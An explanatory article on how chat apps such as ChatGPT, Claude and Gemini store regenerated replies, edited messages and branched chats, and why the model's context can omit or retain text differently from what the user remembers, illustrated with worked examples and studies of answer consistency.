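# Regenerated replies, edited messages and branches: when a chatbot's context differs from what the user remembers

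## What the model receives and how chat apps store alternative versions

Chat apps such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine a large language model, which produces text in response to text, with ordinary software that displays the conversation, stores it and passes it to the model. Many of these apps let users regenerate a reply, which means asking for another reply to the same message (some products label the button "retry" or "try again"). They also let users edit an earlier message and continue from there. Either action can leave several versions of a message at the same point in the conversation. Users can switch between them with version arrows, small controls often marked 1/2 or 2/2.

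The model normally receives only one version of a regenerated reply or edited message. If a user quotes a reply that was on the screen a minute ago, the model can therefore answer that the conversation contains no such reply. This looks like a denial to the user, but it may correctly describe the model's context, which is the text the model receives for one reply, including the earlier messages that the app sends with the new one. Length limits, hidden instructions and a change of model can also make a chatbot seem to forget.

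### The app supplies the past each time

A chat model has no memory of its own between replies. When a user sends another message, the app has to include the earlier exchanges with it or point to a stored copy of them.

Software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its API as stateless by default, meaning that nothing carries over from one request to the next, so the developer must send the full history every time. In Anthropic's example, a program sends three messages to get an answer to the user's second message: the user's greeting, the model's greeting in return and the new question.

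The model need not have written the earlier replies in that list. Anthropic tells developers that they can write these replies themselves, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* shows this with a knock-knock joke. The sample request contains the user's opening, a "Who's there?" attributed to the assistant, and the user's "Orange." The programmer typed all three, and the model continues the joke from there. For the next reply, the model's past words are whatever the list attributes to it, including replies somebody else wrote and excluding any the app left out.

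With newer interfaces, the developer can avoid resending the conversation. A request to OpenAI's API can include the identifier of an earlier response instead of the earlier messages, and Google's *Interactions API* works similarly. In Google's example, the first request introduces a user called Phil. The second contains only the question "What is my name?" and the identifier of the first exchange, which Google's server uses to fetch the history. Anthropic has a comparable feature called message threads, whose beta version dates to 2 November 2026, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

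Even when the provider stores the conversation history, the model still depends on it for every reply. OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as input to the new request, even when the developer sends only an identifier. The stored copies are also temporary. OpenAI saves response objects for 30 days by default, Google keeps exchanges for 55 days on its paid tier and one day on its free tier, and an Anthropic thread expires five minutes after its last request.

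An identifier also determines which version of a conversation the model gets, because it refers to one response and the chain that led to it. If a program has two replies to the same question, it has to choose which one to continue from.

All of this documentation covers services for developers. It does not establish how the same companies' chat apps (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) assemble their requests.

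### The message tree

To keep the versions of a message that an app doesn't send to the model, developer tools commonly store the conversation as a message tree. Each message points to the one before it, so one message can have several continuations. Ably's *Conversation branching*, a guide to one such toolkit, describes the conversation as "a tree, not a list."

Trigger.dev's *Branching conversations*, a guide for people who build chat agents, describes a record for each message that contains its ID, the chat's ID, the ID of its parent (the message before it), whether the user or the assistant wrote it, its content and its creation time. The first message has no parent. Each record identifies only the preceding message, not any that follow, so an app can add a second or third continuation without changing the existing messages.

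Suppose a user asks a gardening question, regenerates the reply and then asks a follow-up. The app stores four messages:

| Message | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question: which vegetable to plant in March | None |
| 2 | The original reply, which recommends peas | 1 |
| 3 | The regenerated reply, which recommends spinach | 1 |
| 4 | The user's follow-up: how deep the seeds should go | 3 |

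Messages 2 and 3 have the same parent, so they are versions of the same reply. Each starts a branch, a line of messages that splits from another at an edited or regenerated message. Message 4 belongs to the spinach branch because its parent is message 3.

To get a reply to message 4, the app sends exactly these messages, in this order:

- message 1, the question
- message 3, the reply that recommends spinach
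- message 4, the follow-up

The software builds the list by following parent pointers back from message 4. The parent of 4 is 3, the parent of 3 is 1, and message 1 has no parent, so the software stops there. This gives 4, 3, 1, which the software reverses to get the conversation in the order the model receives it. The list omits message 2 because it is not the parent of any message on this path.

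The line from message 1 to message 4 is the active path, which the app currently treats as the conversation. During prompt assembly, the app selects and orders stored messages to send to the model, and in this design it mostly follows the active path. Trigger.dev's sample code does the same, and ChatJS's *Threads*, the guide to a software package for branching chats, defines the path as the messages from the root of the tree to the one currently selected. The model receives only the finished list, not the tree, so nothing in the three messages above indicates that another message exists.

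Regenerating uses an even shorter list. When the user asked for another reply to the gardening question, the path ended at message 1, and the model received only the question. According to Ably, the request identifies both the reply to replace and the user message before it, and the history stops where the new branch begins. Ably says in one passage that the server cuts the history and in another that the user's device does, but the resulting list is the same. The spinach reply is therefore a fresh answer rather than a revision of the peas reply, which was not in the model's context.

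Editing follows the same rule. If the user rewrites message 4 to ask about watering, the new message 5 also has message 3 as its parent, and the app sends 1, 3 and 5. If the user rewrites message 1, the new question has no parent, and both replies and the follow-up leave the active path but stay in the database. Trigger.dev recommends never overwriting a message, partly so that the full history stays available for analysis and audits.

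Version arrows let the user switch the active path. assistant-ui's *Message Branching* describes a ready-made control that shows the number of the current version and the total, and that developers can hide when only one version exists. Pressing an arrow can change more than one message. In ChatJS's *Branching*, the app follows the chosen version down to its latest continuation, so if a user switched from spinach to peas, the question about seed depth would disappear too, then return when the user switched back.

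Not every chat system keeps a tree. Cloudflare's *Think* compares two of the company's toolkits. One stores messages in a flat table and deletes the old reply when the user regenerates it. The other keeps the old reply in a tree, so a developer can look up the user's message and get both the original and the regenerated reply. Source code that Mozilla publishes for an AI feature in its browser contains a general retry function that deletes everything from the chosen message to the end of the list. That function belongs to a base class, a template that other parts of the program can override, so the finished browser may behave differently.

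Both designs would give the model the same three messages for the gardening follow-up, but they differ in what the user can check afterwards. If the app stores messages in a tree, the user may be able to go back and find the reply about peas. An app that uses a flat table has deleted that reply, so no record of it remains unless the user copied it or the company holds it elsewhere.

Trigger.dev says ChatGPT, Open WebUI and LibreChat use the tree design. For ChatGPT, the tree in its own page data, covered in the discussion of its disappearing version arrows, is more direct evidence than an outside company's claim.

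### What the user remembers, what the screen shows and what the model receives

A revised conversation exists in three records: the user's memory, the screen and the model's context. The user may remember every message that has appeared, including replies that the app has since replaced. The screen shows only the current versions, and the context holds the messages that the app selected when it assembled the prompt. In the gardening conversation, the user may remember all four messages, while the screen and the context contain only messages 1, 3 and 4.

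The screen and the context match in that case because the app took both from the same path, but developers have to arrange this. A later edition of Trigger.dev's *Branching conversations* instructs them to reload the transcript after a switch "so the visible messages match the next model call." In the earlier edition, the server ignores the browser's list of messages and reads the path from the database, so an outdated browser window could display one branch while the model received another.

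Even when a chat app is working correctly, the screen can show messages that are not in the model's context. Ably's toolkit supports two panes over one conversation tree, each with its own selected branch, so that a user can compare two replies side by side. According to Ably's *Messages and conversation tree*, a new message takes its parent from the position of the pane in which the user sends it. The model therefore does not receive the reply in the other pane, though the user can still see it.

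A context mismatch is a difference between what the user remembers or sees and what the model receives. Missing text is a mismatch in which the user remembers words that are absent from the context:

- The user remembers a reply that recommended peas.
- The context holds the question, the reply that recommended spinach, and the follow-up.

Leftover text is a mismatch in which the context still holds words that the user believes were removed:

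- The user believes that regenerating removed the reply about peas.
- The context holds the question, the reply about peas, the reply about spinach, and the follow-up.

A message tree that works as intended normally leaves out text the user remembers from other branches. If discarded text still reaches the model, the user may have misjudged what a button removes, or the app may have sent more than the active path. Trigger.dev's later guide shows how easily the app could do so. Developers who supply the context themselves have to remove the old reply when a user regenerates, or the program will send it again. The guide also covers messages that the software recovers after the database has missed a save. If the developer adds them to whichever branch is open, two branches can get mixed. Other systems build the prompt from a chronological log, which can send discarded messages even when nothing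 has failed.

An app that always continues from the newest message in the tree can produce both kinds of mismatch. Suppose the user switches back to the reply about peas and asks how much sun they need. The app would attach this question to message 4 and send messages 1, 3, 4 and the new question. The model would not receive the reply about peas, which the user is looking at, but would receive the spinach exchange, which the user thought they had left. Trigger.dev's earlier sample code also continues from the newest end of the tree, but it avoids the error by giving the end of the selected branch a new date. The later edition warns against relying on the newest message and has developers store the user's choice of branch explicitly.

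That edition also includes a test that branches stay separate. The developer tells the agent that a trip's destination is Oslo, starts a second branch from the agent's reply and changes the destination there to Tokyo. When asked for the destination, the agent should answer Oslo on the original branch and Tokyo on the new one. The developer then reloads the page and asks again on both. Trigger.dev includes the reload because a program that keeps the choice of branch only in memory can answer correctly at first but lose the choice when the server process restarts.

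## Regenerated replies: asking about an answer that was replaced

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen and paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) together. The chatbot advises against combining them without asking a pharmacist. The user regenerates the reply, and the chatbot now answers that most adults can take both if they stay within the limit for each. The user then writes, "You warned me about this a minute ago."

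In this fictional example, an app that uses a message tree has stored four messages:

| Message | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question: whether they can take the two medicines together | None |
| 2 | The cautious reply, with the warning | 1 |
| 3 | The permissive reply | 1 |
| 4 | The user's statement: "You warned me about this a minute ago" | 3 |

To get a reply to message 4, the app sends this list:

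- message 1, the question about the two medicines
- message 3, the permissive reply
- message 4, the statement that the chatbot gave a warning

The warning is missing because it appears only in message 2, which is not on the path from message 4 back to the question. If the model answers that it gave no warning, its answer is correct for these three messages, even though the user read the warning in message 2.

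The missing warning can also affect later advice. If the user asks how many hours to leave between the tablets, the model answers based on a conversation where the only advice so far is that the combination is fine.

### Switching back to the cautious reply

Now the user presses the version arrow to return from 2/2 to 1/2. The cautious reply comes back on the screen, and message 4 disappears because it belongs to the permissive branch. The user types the same sentence again, and the app stores it as message 5, whose parent is message 2. The model receives:

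- message 1, the question about the two medicines
- message 2, the cautious reply
- message 5, the statement that the chatbot gave a warning

This time the warning is in the context, so the model can acknowledge it and explain the reasons for it. The correct answer to the same user message therefore depends on the branch.

The permissive reply is now missing from the context, so if the user asks, "Then why did you say it was fine?", the model has no record of having said so. The user can't get a proper answer to "Which of your two replies is right?" on either branch, because neither contains both replies. For the model to compare them, the user would have to paste the missing one into a message, and the model would receive it as part of the user's text.

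Scholarly, a small company that sells an AI chat tool, describes the same behaviour to its customers. According to its *Retrying with a Different Model*, the AI uses the selected version as context for follow-up messages. Switching to an older version "rolls the conversation context back to that point", and anything the user wrote afterwards stays attached to the version it followed.

### Why two replies to one question can contradict each other

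A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. Each choice affects the ones that follow. If the reply about the medicines begins with "Yes", the rest will probably explain why the combination is safe, whereas a reply that begins with "Check" will probably go on to the risks.

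Regenerating a reply means generating it again from the same question, so the new reply can contradict the old one even if the model and its settings are the same.

A simple calculation illustrates how often this could happen. Suppose the model answers yes to a question with probability 0.7 and no with probability 0.3, and that the two replies are independent. The replies can disagree in two ways:

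- yes and then no, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- no and then yes, with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The total is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. More generally, if the probability of yes is *p*, two replies disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This peaks at 0.5 when yes and no are equally likely, and falls to about 0.1 when the model answers yes 95% of the time.

The 0.42 figure applies before the user has seen either reply. If the cautious reply counts as a no, the user in the medicine example has already received the less likely answer, and the chance that the next reply contradicts it is 0.7. Repeated attempts also make a contradiction more likely. With three replies, the chance that they don't all agree is 1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³ = 0.63. Someone who regenerates because they dislike an answer, and stops when it changes, will often end up with two replies that contradict each other.

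### How often repeated replies disagree

Researchers have measured how much a model's answers vary by asking it the same question several times. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management journals was true or false. In mid-2025, GPT-5 mini gave the same answer all ten times for 86.8% of the hypotheses (72.9% correctly and 13.9% incorrectly). Its answers to the remaining 13.2% were mixed. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, Mesut Cicek describes cases with "five true, five false".

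A user who regenerates once sees two replies rather than ten, so 13.2% overstates the chance of a contradiction. Ten answers form 45 possible pairs. If one answer differs from the other nine, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree (20%), and if the answers split evenly, 25 do (56%). Averaged over all 719 hypotheses, the chance that two replies disagree is therefore between 3% and 7%, so most users who regenerated an answer to one of these questions would see no change. For a hypothesis with mixed answers, the chance is between 20% and 56%, a range that includes the 0.42 in the illustration.

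Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the medicine example in *Can I Take Another Dose?*. They asked eight models 230 consumer questions about doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen, five times each. Of these, 145 came from Reddit, and 50 were mainly about taking several medicines. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "ambiguous". "Ambiguous" meant that the question lacked necessary information or required clinical judgement.

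The researchers calculated the share of the five replies that matched the most common one. It averaged 93.6% for GPT-5.6-terra, 87.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and 80.5% for Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model. Two replies differ more often than these figures suggest. If four of five replies match, the share is 80%, but four of the ten possible pairs disagree. The results imply that two replies disagree about 9% to 13% of the time for GPT-5.6-terra and 17% to 25% for GPT-5.4-mini. In some of these pairs, one answer is definite and the other is "ambiguous", much like the permissive and cautious replies in the example.

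Getting the same answer twice is not strong evidence that it is correct. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent of the eight models, but its most common answer matched the human annotators' label on only 54.8% of questions.

Those two experiments required short, fixed answers. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected free-form replies to 270 real users' questions about digital security and privacy. They ran each question ten times at the models' default settings, with reasoning and web search on for the commercial models. Software compared the relevant passages in all 45 pairs of replies to each question and scored how much they supported each other. The researchers counted a question as consistently answered if its average score exceeded 0.5. GPT-5.5 met that threshold on 97.0% of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 92.2%.

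Individual pairs can conflict even when the average is above 0.5, so these percentages don't give the chance that regenerating will produce a contradiction. In one of the researchers' examples, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS, the encrypted form of a web connection, makes a site safe. It answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees encryption and validates the domain, but in another it insisted that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored at least 9 out of 10 for quality, and a user who read only one of them would have had little reason to doubt it.

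Disagreement also depends on what counts as a different answer. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) had 19 model configurations rate healthcare scenarios on five- or seven-point scales, ten times per condition. The most common rating accounted for a median of 63% to 84% of replies, depending on the question. Even a one-point difference counts as a change here, though a user might not notice it in an ordinary reply.

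A long assessment has more places where a model's answer can vary. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) reports a test in which an AI system reviewed each patient's medicines ten times and another language model scored the reviews. The scores stayed close together, with a standard deviation below 0.1, for only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%). The variation from the scoring itself was about a fifth as large, which suggests that most of the variation came from the reviews.

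All five experiments measure the effect of repeating a question, not what happens when people regenerate replies in a chat app, where users choose which ones to replace and the app may change the model.

### Retrying with a different model

A different model may assign different probabilities to the same answers. If one model answers yes with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.2, their replies disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is higher than two yes-or-no replies from any single model can reach. In the experiment by Kousar and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini approved 48.2% of the doses that the product rules prohibit, while GPT-5.6-terra approved 14.9%. A user who switched from GPT-5.6-terra to GPT-4o-mini could easily see a refusal turn into permission.

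Scholarly's retry button opens a menu of models, and the company recommends it for comparing them on hard questions. The new reply appears below the original, and the user can continue from either. The documentation for GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, is less clear. In February 2025, GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* announced the reload button and the option to switch between versions. Two months later, GitHub (2025) added a choice of model and said the retry would keep "all previous conversation context". This probably means the messages before the user's prompt, but it could also include the replaced reply. In its current instructions, GitHub tells users they can switch between responses to compare them, but doesn't specify which one the next message continues from.

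In ChatGPT, the model can change without the user choosing another one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, describes three ways this can happen:

- With the Instant setting, ChatGPT can switch automatically to the slower Thinking model for complex requests.
- Plus and Go subscribers who reach their message limit continue with a smaller model.
- Old chats that began with a retired model continue with its replacement.

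The "you" in "you warned me" may therefore refer to a model that is no longer answering. The current model can still read the warning if the app sends it the earlier model's reply.

The same OpenAI help page explains how to retry a reply in ChatGPT but does not specify which reply the model receives afterwards. The three-message list at the start of the medicine example is therefore an expectation based on message trees and Scholarly's documented behaviour, and the page does not confirm it for ChatGPT.

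### Drafts and side-by-side replies

A user can also read several candidate replies without pressing a regenerate button. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* describes an option to view other drafts of the latest response by opening a list and clicking a draft. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from April 2026, describes a regenerate button and arrows for switching between versions. Neither explains whether the draft or version on the screen is the one the model receives with the next message.

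Google does let users regenerate only the most recent response, and view other drafts only for that response. Suppose the cautious and permissive replies about the medicines had been two drafts in Gemini. Once the user had written "you warned me about this" and received an answer, they could no longer have looked for the warning in the other drafts of the earlier reply.

Some products show two replies side by side and ask which is better. Google's *Feedback policies* covers such a vote in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and gives the purpose as learning which outputs users find most helpful. That stated purpose doesn't establish which reply stays in the conversation. ChatGPT has a similar feature. In *Incorrect use of UI/UX when choosing "Which response do you prefer?"*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes getting two replies to an ordinary message without having rated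 anything.

Choosing a reply in this kind of prompt gives feedback on quality, but it may also determine how the conversation continues. Another forum user reports an extreme case in *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*. One of the two replies appeared to contain the beginning of the chat's log. The user clicked it "for fun", and ChatGPT returned to an earlier part of the conversation, without any of the later messages. If the account is accurate, the click moved the user to a different branch, but the account is unverified and may describe a fault rather than the intended design.

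Products that query several models at once can keep the models' replies separate. TypingMind's *Multi-Model Chats New Updates and Improvements* (2025) announces a parallel mode in which each model has its own timeline and message history. If one model gave the cautious reply and another the permissive one, each would continue from its own answer, so "you warned me" would be true only of the cautious model.

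Open WebUI, an interface that people can run on their own servers, can merge the replies instead. According to Open WebUI's *Multi-Model Chats*, the merge function sends the original prompt and all the models' answers to a "Synthesizer Model", which writes a combined reply. An add-on, *Multi Model Context Merger*, inserts the replies from the previous turn into the context for the next one. With the add-on, a user who had received both answers about the medicines could ask about the warning, which should be in the next model's context.

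### Why the mismatch is easy to miss

The user in the medicine example has no obvious reason to think anything is missing. They read the warning in the same window, under the same question, a minute before they referred to it. They may also think the chatbot added the permissive reply to its earlier advice, as a pharmacist might say "actually, it should be fine" after checking a reference book. In a conversation between people, both would have heard the warning.

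In the finished thread, however, the question, the permissive reply and the user's next message read as a continuous conversation. Nothing in the permissive reply refers to a warning or explains a change of advice. The main sign that another version exists is the small counter beside the reply, which shows how many versions there are but not that one gives the opposite advice.

Some interfaces don't even show the counter. One ChatGPT user complains in *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web* that users can no longer access the old reply after a retry, so they have to copy every important answer before retrying. A forum reply to ZhurinovBeket, in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, also describes "Try again" as replacing the previous response. A user who did not copy the warning then has only their memory of it, while the thread appears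 complete.

How often people lose track of which version they selected depends on human memory and can't be determined from the design of the interfaces. Even a user who remembers regenerating the reply may assume that the chatbot has access to both answers, since it wrote both in the same conversation.

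## Edited messages and copied chats in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Editing an early message can remove more from a chatbot's context than regenerating the latest reply, because all the later messages belong to the old wording. Suppose a user plans a birthday dinner for fifteen guests with a chatbot's help. Several turns later, more people accept the invitation, so the user goes back to the first message and changes "fifteen guests" to "fifty". In this fictional example, an app that uses a message tree ends up with nine messages:

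| Message | Content | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question: what main course to cook for fifteen guests | None |
| 2 | The reply, which recommends two trays of lasagne | 1 |
| 3 | The user's next message: one guest has a nut allergy, and what would work for dessert? | 2 |
| 4 | The reply, which recommends an apple crumble without nuts | 3 |
| 5 | The user's question: how much wine to buy | 4 |
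| 6 | The reply, which recommends eight bottles, or about half a bottle each | 5 |
| 7 | The edited question: what main course to cook for fifty guests | None |
| 8 | The reply, which recommends chilli | 7 |
| 9 | The user's follow-up: "Now scale up the dessert" | 8 |

To get a reply to message 9, the app sends this list:

- message 7, the question about fifty guests
- message 8, the reply that recommends chilli
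- message 9, the request to scale up the dessert

The crumble and the nut allergy are missing from these three messages. The model may ask which dessert the user means. If it picks one instead, it could recommend an almond cake.

In a message tree, the discussion of dessert and wine stays attached to the original opening message. The user, who changed only one word, may expect the rest of the plan to stay in place, as it would in a word processor.

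When the user in the medicine example regenerated a reply, the context lost only text the chatbot had written. Here it also loses the user's mention of a guest's allergy, which the model can't infer, although it can come up with a new dessert.

### One edit in three products

Artificial Ideas' *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports a test of all three products, last checked on 5 May 2026:

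| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen after the edit | The edited message and a new reply | The edited message and a new reply | The edited message and a new reply |
| The original message and reply | Stored, with version arrows that lead back to them | Stored, with version arrows that lead back to them | Gone from the thread |
| Notice during the edit | The edit will create a new branch | None | None |
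| What the model receives next | The branch on the screen, according to one user | Not tested | Not tested |

Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, drafted that page, and the comparison favours Anthropic's product, which is a reason for caution. The page also mistakenly links ChatGPT's version arrows to a September 2025 OpenAI announcement that was about copying a conversation into a new chat. The companies' help pages confirm only part of the table.

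#### Claude

In the dinner example, Claude would show messages 7 and 8, with 2/2 beside the edited question. If the user pressed the arrow, the conversation about fifteen guests would reappear, including the mention of the allergy.

According to Artificial Ideas, a panel appears under the text while the user is editing a message in Claude. It begins, "Editing this message will create a new conversation branch", and explains that arrows switch between branches, which is how the user gets back to the old messages. The panel has no warning that Claude won't receive those messages while the user is on the new branch, and a user could easily take it as an assurance that nothing will be lost.

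In a help centre guide to building small apps with Claude, Anthropic confirms that clicking "Edit" on any previous message creates a new conversation branch, and suggests doing this to experiment. That includes early messages, so it applies to the guest number. The guide doesn't describe the warning or specify what Claude receives after the edit.

Elsewhere in the help centre, Anthropic says that Claude "only retains context within a single conversation." This could mislead someone who has edited a message, because both branches belong to the same conversation but Claude works from only one of them. A user quoted by Artificial Ideas, Manish Bansilal Choudhary, states this limit most clearly: "Claude only works from whichever branch you are currently on." His account fits the way a message tree works, but Anthropic does not confirm it in these help texts.

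Even the selected branch may not reach Claude word for word. Since November 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the app has summarised earlier messages when a chat approaches the length limit. A dinner plan of nine short messages would be too short to be summarised.

The notice may have changed since May. On 16 September 2026, Anthropic began gradually releasing a new interface that combines ordinary chats with Cowork, its tool for longer tasks. The company told users that their existing chats would carry over but did not mention branches. The release notes from October 2025 to mid-November 2026 contain no entry on editing a sent message. A June 2026 entry about editing in place concerns drafts that Claude writes, such as reports, which the user can mark up beside the chat.

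#### ChatGPT

OpenAI told users in June 2026 that they could edit any of their messages by clicking a pencil icon on the web or pressing and holding the message on a phone. A user who followed these instructions to correct the guest number would not learn from them that the edit also removes the allergy from the active path, or that the original conversation might still exist.

Artificial Ideas describes a user on OpenAI's forum who edited a message in the middle of a chat, saw the conversation shrink and posted in alarm. Another user pointed out the small 2/2 control, and the first replied with relief, "at least that the info is not lost." The episode supports the claim that ChatGPT keeps both versions, but it also shows that the control alone did not make clear to this user what the edit had done.

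ChatGPT's editing controls changed for some users during 2026. Users in the forum thread *Removal of arrows to navigate between prompt versions* describe a list of versions with a "Branch from here" option in place of the arrows. A user in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* could no longer edit a message after sending the next one. A user with that restriction could not change the guest number in the first message.

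OpenAI's more recent documentation does not show which of these designs is now standard. *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, has no instructions for editing or retrying. The *ChatGPT release notes* list dozens of changes between late June and the end of October 2026, even minor ones such as sticker packs, but none to message editing or versions.

User reports and one test are the only evidence that ChatGPT keeps the old version of an edited message. As with regenerated replies, OpenAI's help pages don't confirm what the model receives after an edit.

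#### Gemini

Google tells Gemini users to edit a prompt by clicking "Edit text" beside it, changing the text and clicking "Update". Gemini then regenerates the response. An August 2026 copy of the instructions doesn't cover whether Gemini keeps the original prompt or what happens to later messages.

In the test by Artificial Ideas, the tester edited a question about British desserts to ask about German ones. Gemini replaced both the prompt and the reply, and offered no arrows to bring them back. The result was the same in its Fast and Thinking modes. The only visible trace of the old question was the chat's title in the sidebar, which did not change. A chat about dinner for fifty could therefore still be titled "Dinner for fifteen".

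Artificial Ideas also reports that this behaviour was only a couple of weeks old. Previously, the pencil icon copied the prompt into the box for new messages and left the original exchange where it was. Google's help pages don't confirm the change, because *Use the Gemini web app* gave the same three steps in October 2024.

The dessert test had only one question and one answer, so it doesn't show what would happen to the dinner conversation, where four messages follow the first exchange. If Gemini removes everything after an edited prompt, the model will receive the same three messages as it would if the chat were stored as a tree, but the user won't be able to go back and find the mention of the allergy.

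If Gemini replaces only the first exchange, the model will receive a mixture of the two plans:

- message 7, the question about fifty guests
- message 8, the reply that recommends chilli
- messages 3 and 4, about the nut allergy and the crumble
- messages 5 and 6, about the wine
- message 9, the request to scale up the dessert

This list keeps the allergy, but also the estimate of eight bottles of wine. Half a bottle each for fifty people would be 25 bottles. Anyone who read the thread from the top would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had recommended eight bottles for fifty guests.

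Google may also let users edit only their latest prompt, just as it lets them regenerate only the latest reply. If the test result is right, Gemini keeps the old reply available when the user regenerates it but removes it when the user edits the prompt above it.

The original wording of an edited prompt may still be stored elsewhere after it disappears from the thread. Google treats a user's recent chats and their Gemini Apps Activity as separate records, but doesn't specify whether the original stays in the activity record. The test is evidence that Gemini removes the original from the conversation, but not that Google deletes it from its servers.

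### "Branch in a new chat"

A user can also try a different plan in a copy of the conversation, leaving the original unchanged. OpenAI announced on 4 September 2025 that "you can now branch conversations in ChatGPT", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* (2025). The feature was initially available only on the web, to all logged-in users, including those without a subscription. It reached the iPhone and Android apps on 15 December 2025, TechRadar's *The ChatGPT app just got a big upgrade on iOS and Android* (2025) reports.

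Google followed in 2026 with conversation branching in Gemini. Android Authority's *Gemini is all set to branch out with a new ChatGPT-style feature* describes an unreleased version that its reporters activated in the Google app in March. Phonandroid's *Cette nouveauté discrète de Gemini va enfin mettre de l'ordre dans vos conversations* (2026) reports that Josh Woodward, a vice-president at Google, posted on 23 April that branching was available to 20% of users, with more to come. The blog Jetstream (2026) found it in the Android and iPhone apps between late May and early June. Google's main instructions for Gemini still did not mention it in August.

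Both features work much the same way. The user opens a menu under one of the chatbot's replies and selects "Branch in a new chat" ("Branch in new chat" in Gemini). The app opens a second chat that contains the conversation up to that reply. Later messages stay in the original chat.

Suppose the user had never edited the first message of the dinner plan and instead selected this option under message 6, the reply about wine. In the copy, they write, "What if fifty people came?" The model receives:

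- messages 1 to 6, from the question about fifteen guests to the estimate of eight bottles
- the new question about fifty people

The allergy is in the context this time. So are the quantities for fifteen people, which the model has to revise.

The new chat's contents depend on where the user makes the copy. If they choose message 2 to reconsider the lasagne, the new chat leaves out messages 3 to 6. The mention of the allergy is missing, as it was after the edit, but the user can still find it in the original chat.

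A copy also still contains the words "fifteen guests", because the option to copy a chat appears under the chatbot's replies, and even the first reply comes after the user's first message. The user has to add a correction or edit the message in the copy, and an edit there should remove the later messages from the copy's active path in the same way.

Neither OpenAI's instructions nor the reports on Gemini explain whether a copied chat includes alternative versions of its messages. If the app copies only the currently selected versions, a reply that the user had replaced by regenerating it before making the copy would exist only in the original chat.

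Phonandroid suggests that branching helps Gemini keep track of the context, because the chatbot tends to drift in very long discussions. That could be useful to someone who branches from an early reply to leave out a long tangent. But a branch from the latest reply copies the whole conversation, so it starts out as long as the original.

Press accounts differ on whether Claude has an equivalent to ChatGPT's branched chats. BGR's *ChatGPT Just Got A Useful New Feature No Other Chatbot Can Match* lists Claude among the chatbots without them, while Phonandroid claims that Claude has long offered branches. They may mean different features. Editing a message in Claude creates a branch within the same chat, but Anthropic's release notes for the past year have no entry on copying part of a conversation into a new one.

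### Quoting something from the other chat

After the user makes a copy from message 6, the two dinner chats develop separately:

| | Original chat | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared beginning | Messages 1 to 6: lasagne, nut allergy, crumble and wine for fifteen guests | The same six messages |
| The user's next question | How to arrange the seating | What to do if fifty people came |
| The reply | Three tables of five | Hire a caterer, at about £20 a head |

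The next day, the user opens the original chat and writes, "What would the caterer you recommended charge for fifteen?" The model receives the six shared messages, the exchange about seating and this question. It has no record of a caterer, so it can truthfully answer that it hasn't recommended one in this conversation.

The user may scroll up to check and find nothing unusual, because the lasagne, the allergy and the wine are all there as they remember them from the copy. They would have to notice that the conversation continues differently after message 6.

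The shared beginning also makes the chatbot look inconsistent. If the user quotes the advice about crumble, the model can confirm it in either chat, but it can confirm the caterer's price only in the copy. A user who doesn't know which chat they are in would see the chatbot acknowledge one remark and deny another from what seems to be the same discussion.

If the user supplies the missing figure in the original chat by writing "You said £20 a head," the model can multiply £20 by fifteen and answer £300. But the user hasn't mentioned that the price came from a conversation about fifty guests, and a caterer might charge more per person for a small party.

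BGR reports that ChatGPT gives the copy a title that starts with "Branch" and lists it as a separate chat, not nested under the original. Android Authority saw a similar "Branch:" tag in the early version of Gemini's feature. Neither outlet describes a marker on the original chat, where the user asked about the caterer. Information about the caterer may still be available to the model in the copy, because memory features can carry information from one chat to another.

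The technology site Ars Technica has argued that branching shows chatbots are not people with fixed viewpoints. The dinner chats support part of this argument. A person who had planned the seating and recommended the caterer would normally remember both, and the user could ask them to reconcile the two. Without a memory feature, the model in each chat has only that chat to work from.

The two chats are weaker evidence about viewpoints. Their advice differs because the user asked different questions, and a human party planner might also recommend lasagne for fifteen guests and a caterer for fifty. Asking the same question in two copies of the same chat would be a better test. Sampling could make the answers differ, but for most questions in the experiment by Cicek and colleagues, it did not. A model can answer a question consistently without having a record of the answer it gave in another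 chat.

### Keeping, overwriting or copying

If the user notices after an edit that the allergy is missing, the quickest way to recover it is to switch back with the version arrows, copy the sentence and paste it into the new branch. The arrows also let users compare two wordings in the same place, which is why several users in *Removal of arrows to navigate between prompt versions* want them back for revising prompts and scenes.

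The arrows help only if people notice them and can tell which version is which. A user in *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?* complains that they can no longer see which prompt produced an earlier version. Claude shows its notice when the user edits the message, so someone who returns to the chat a week later sees only the counter and can't tell from it that the hidden version mentions an allergy.

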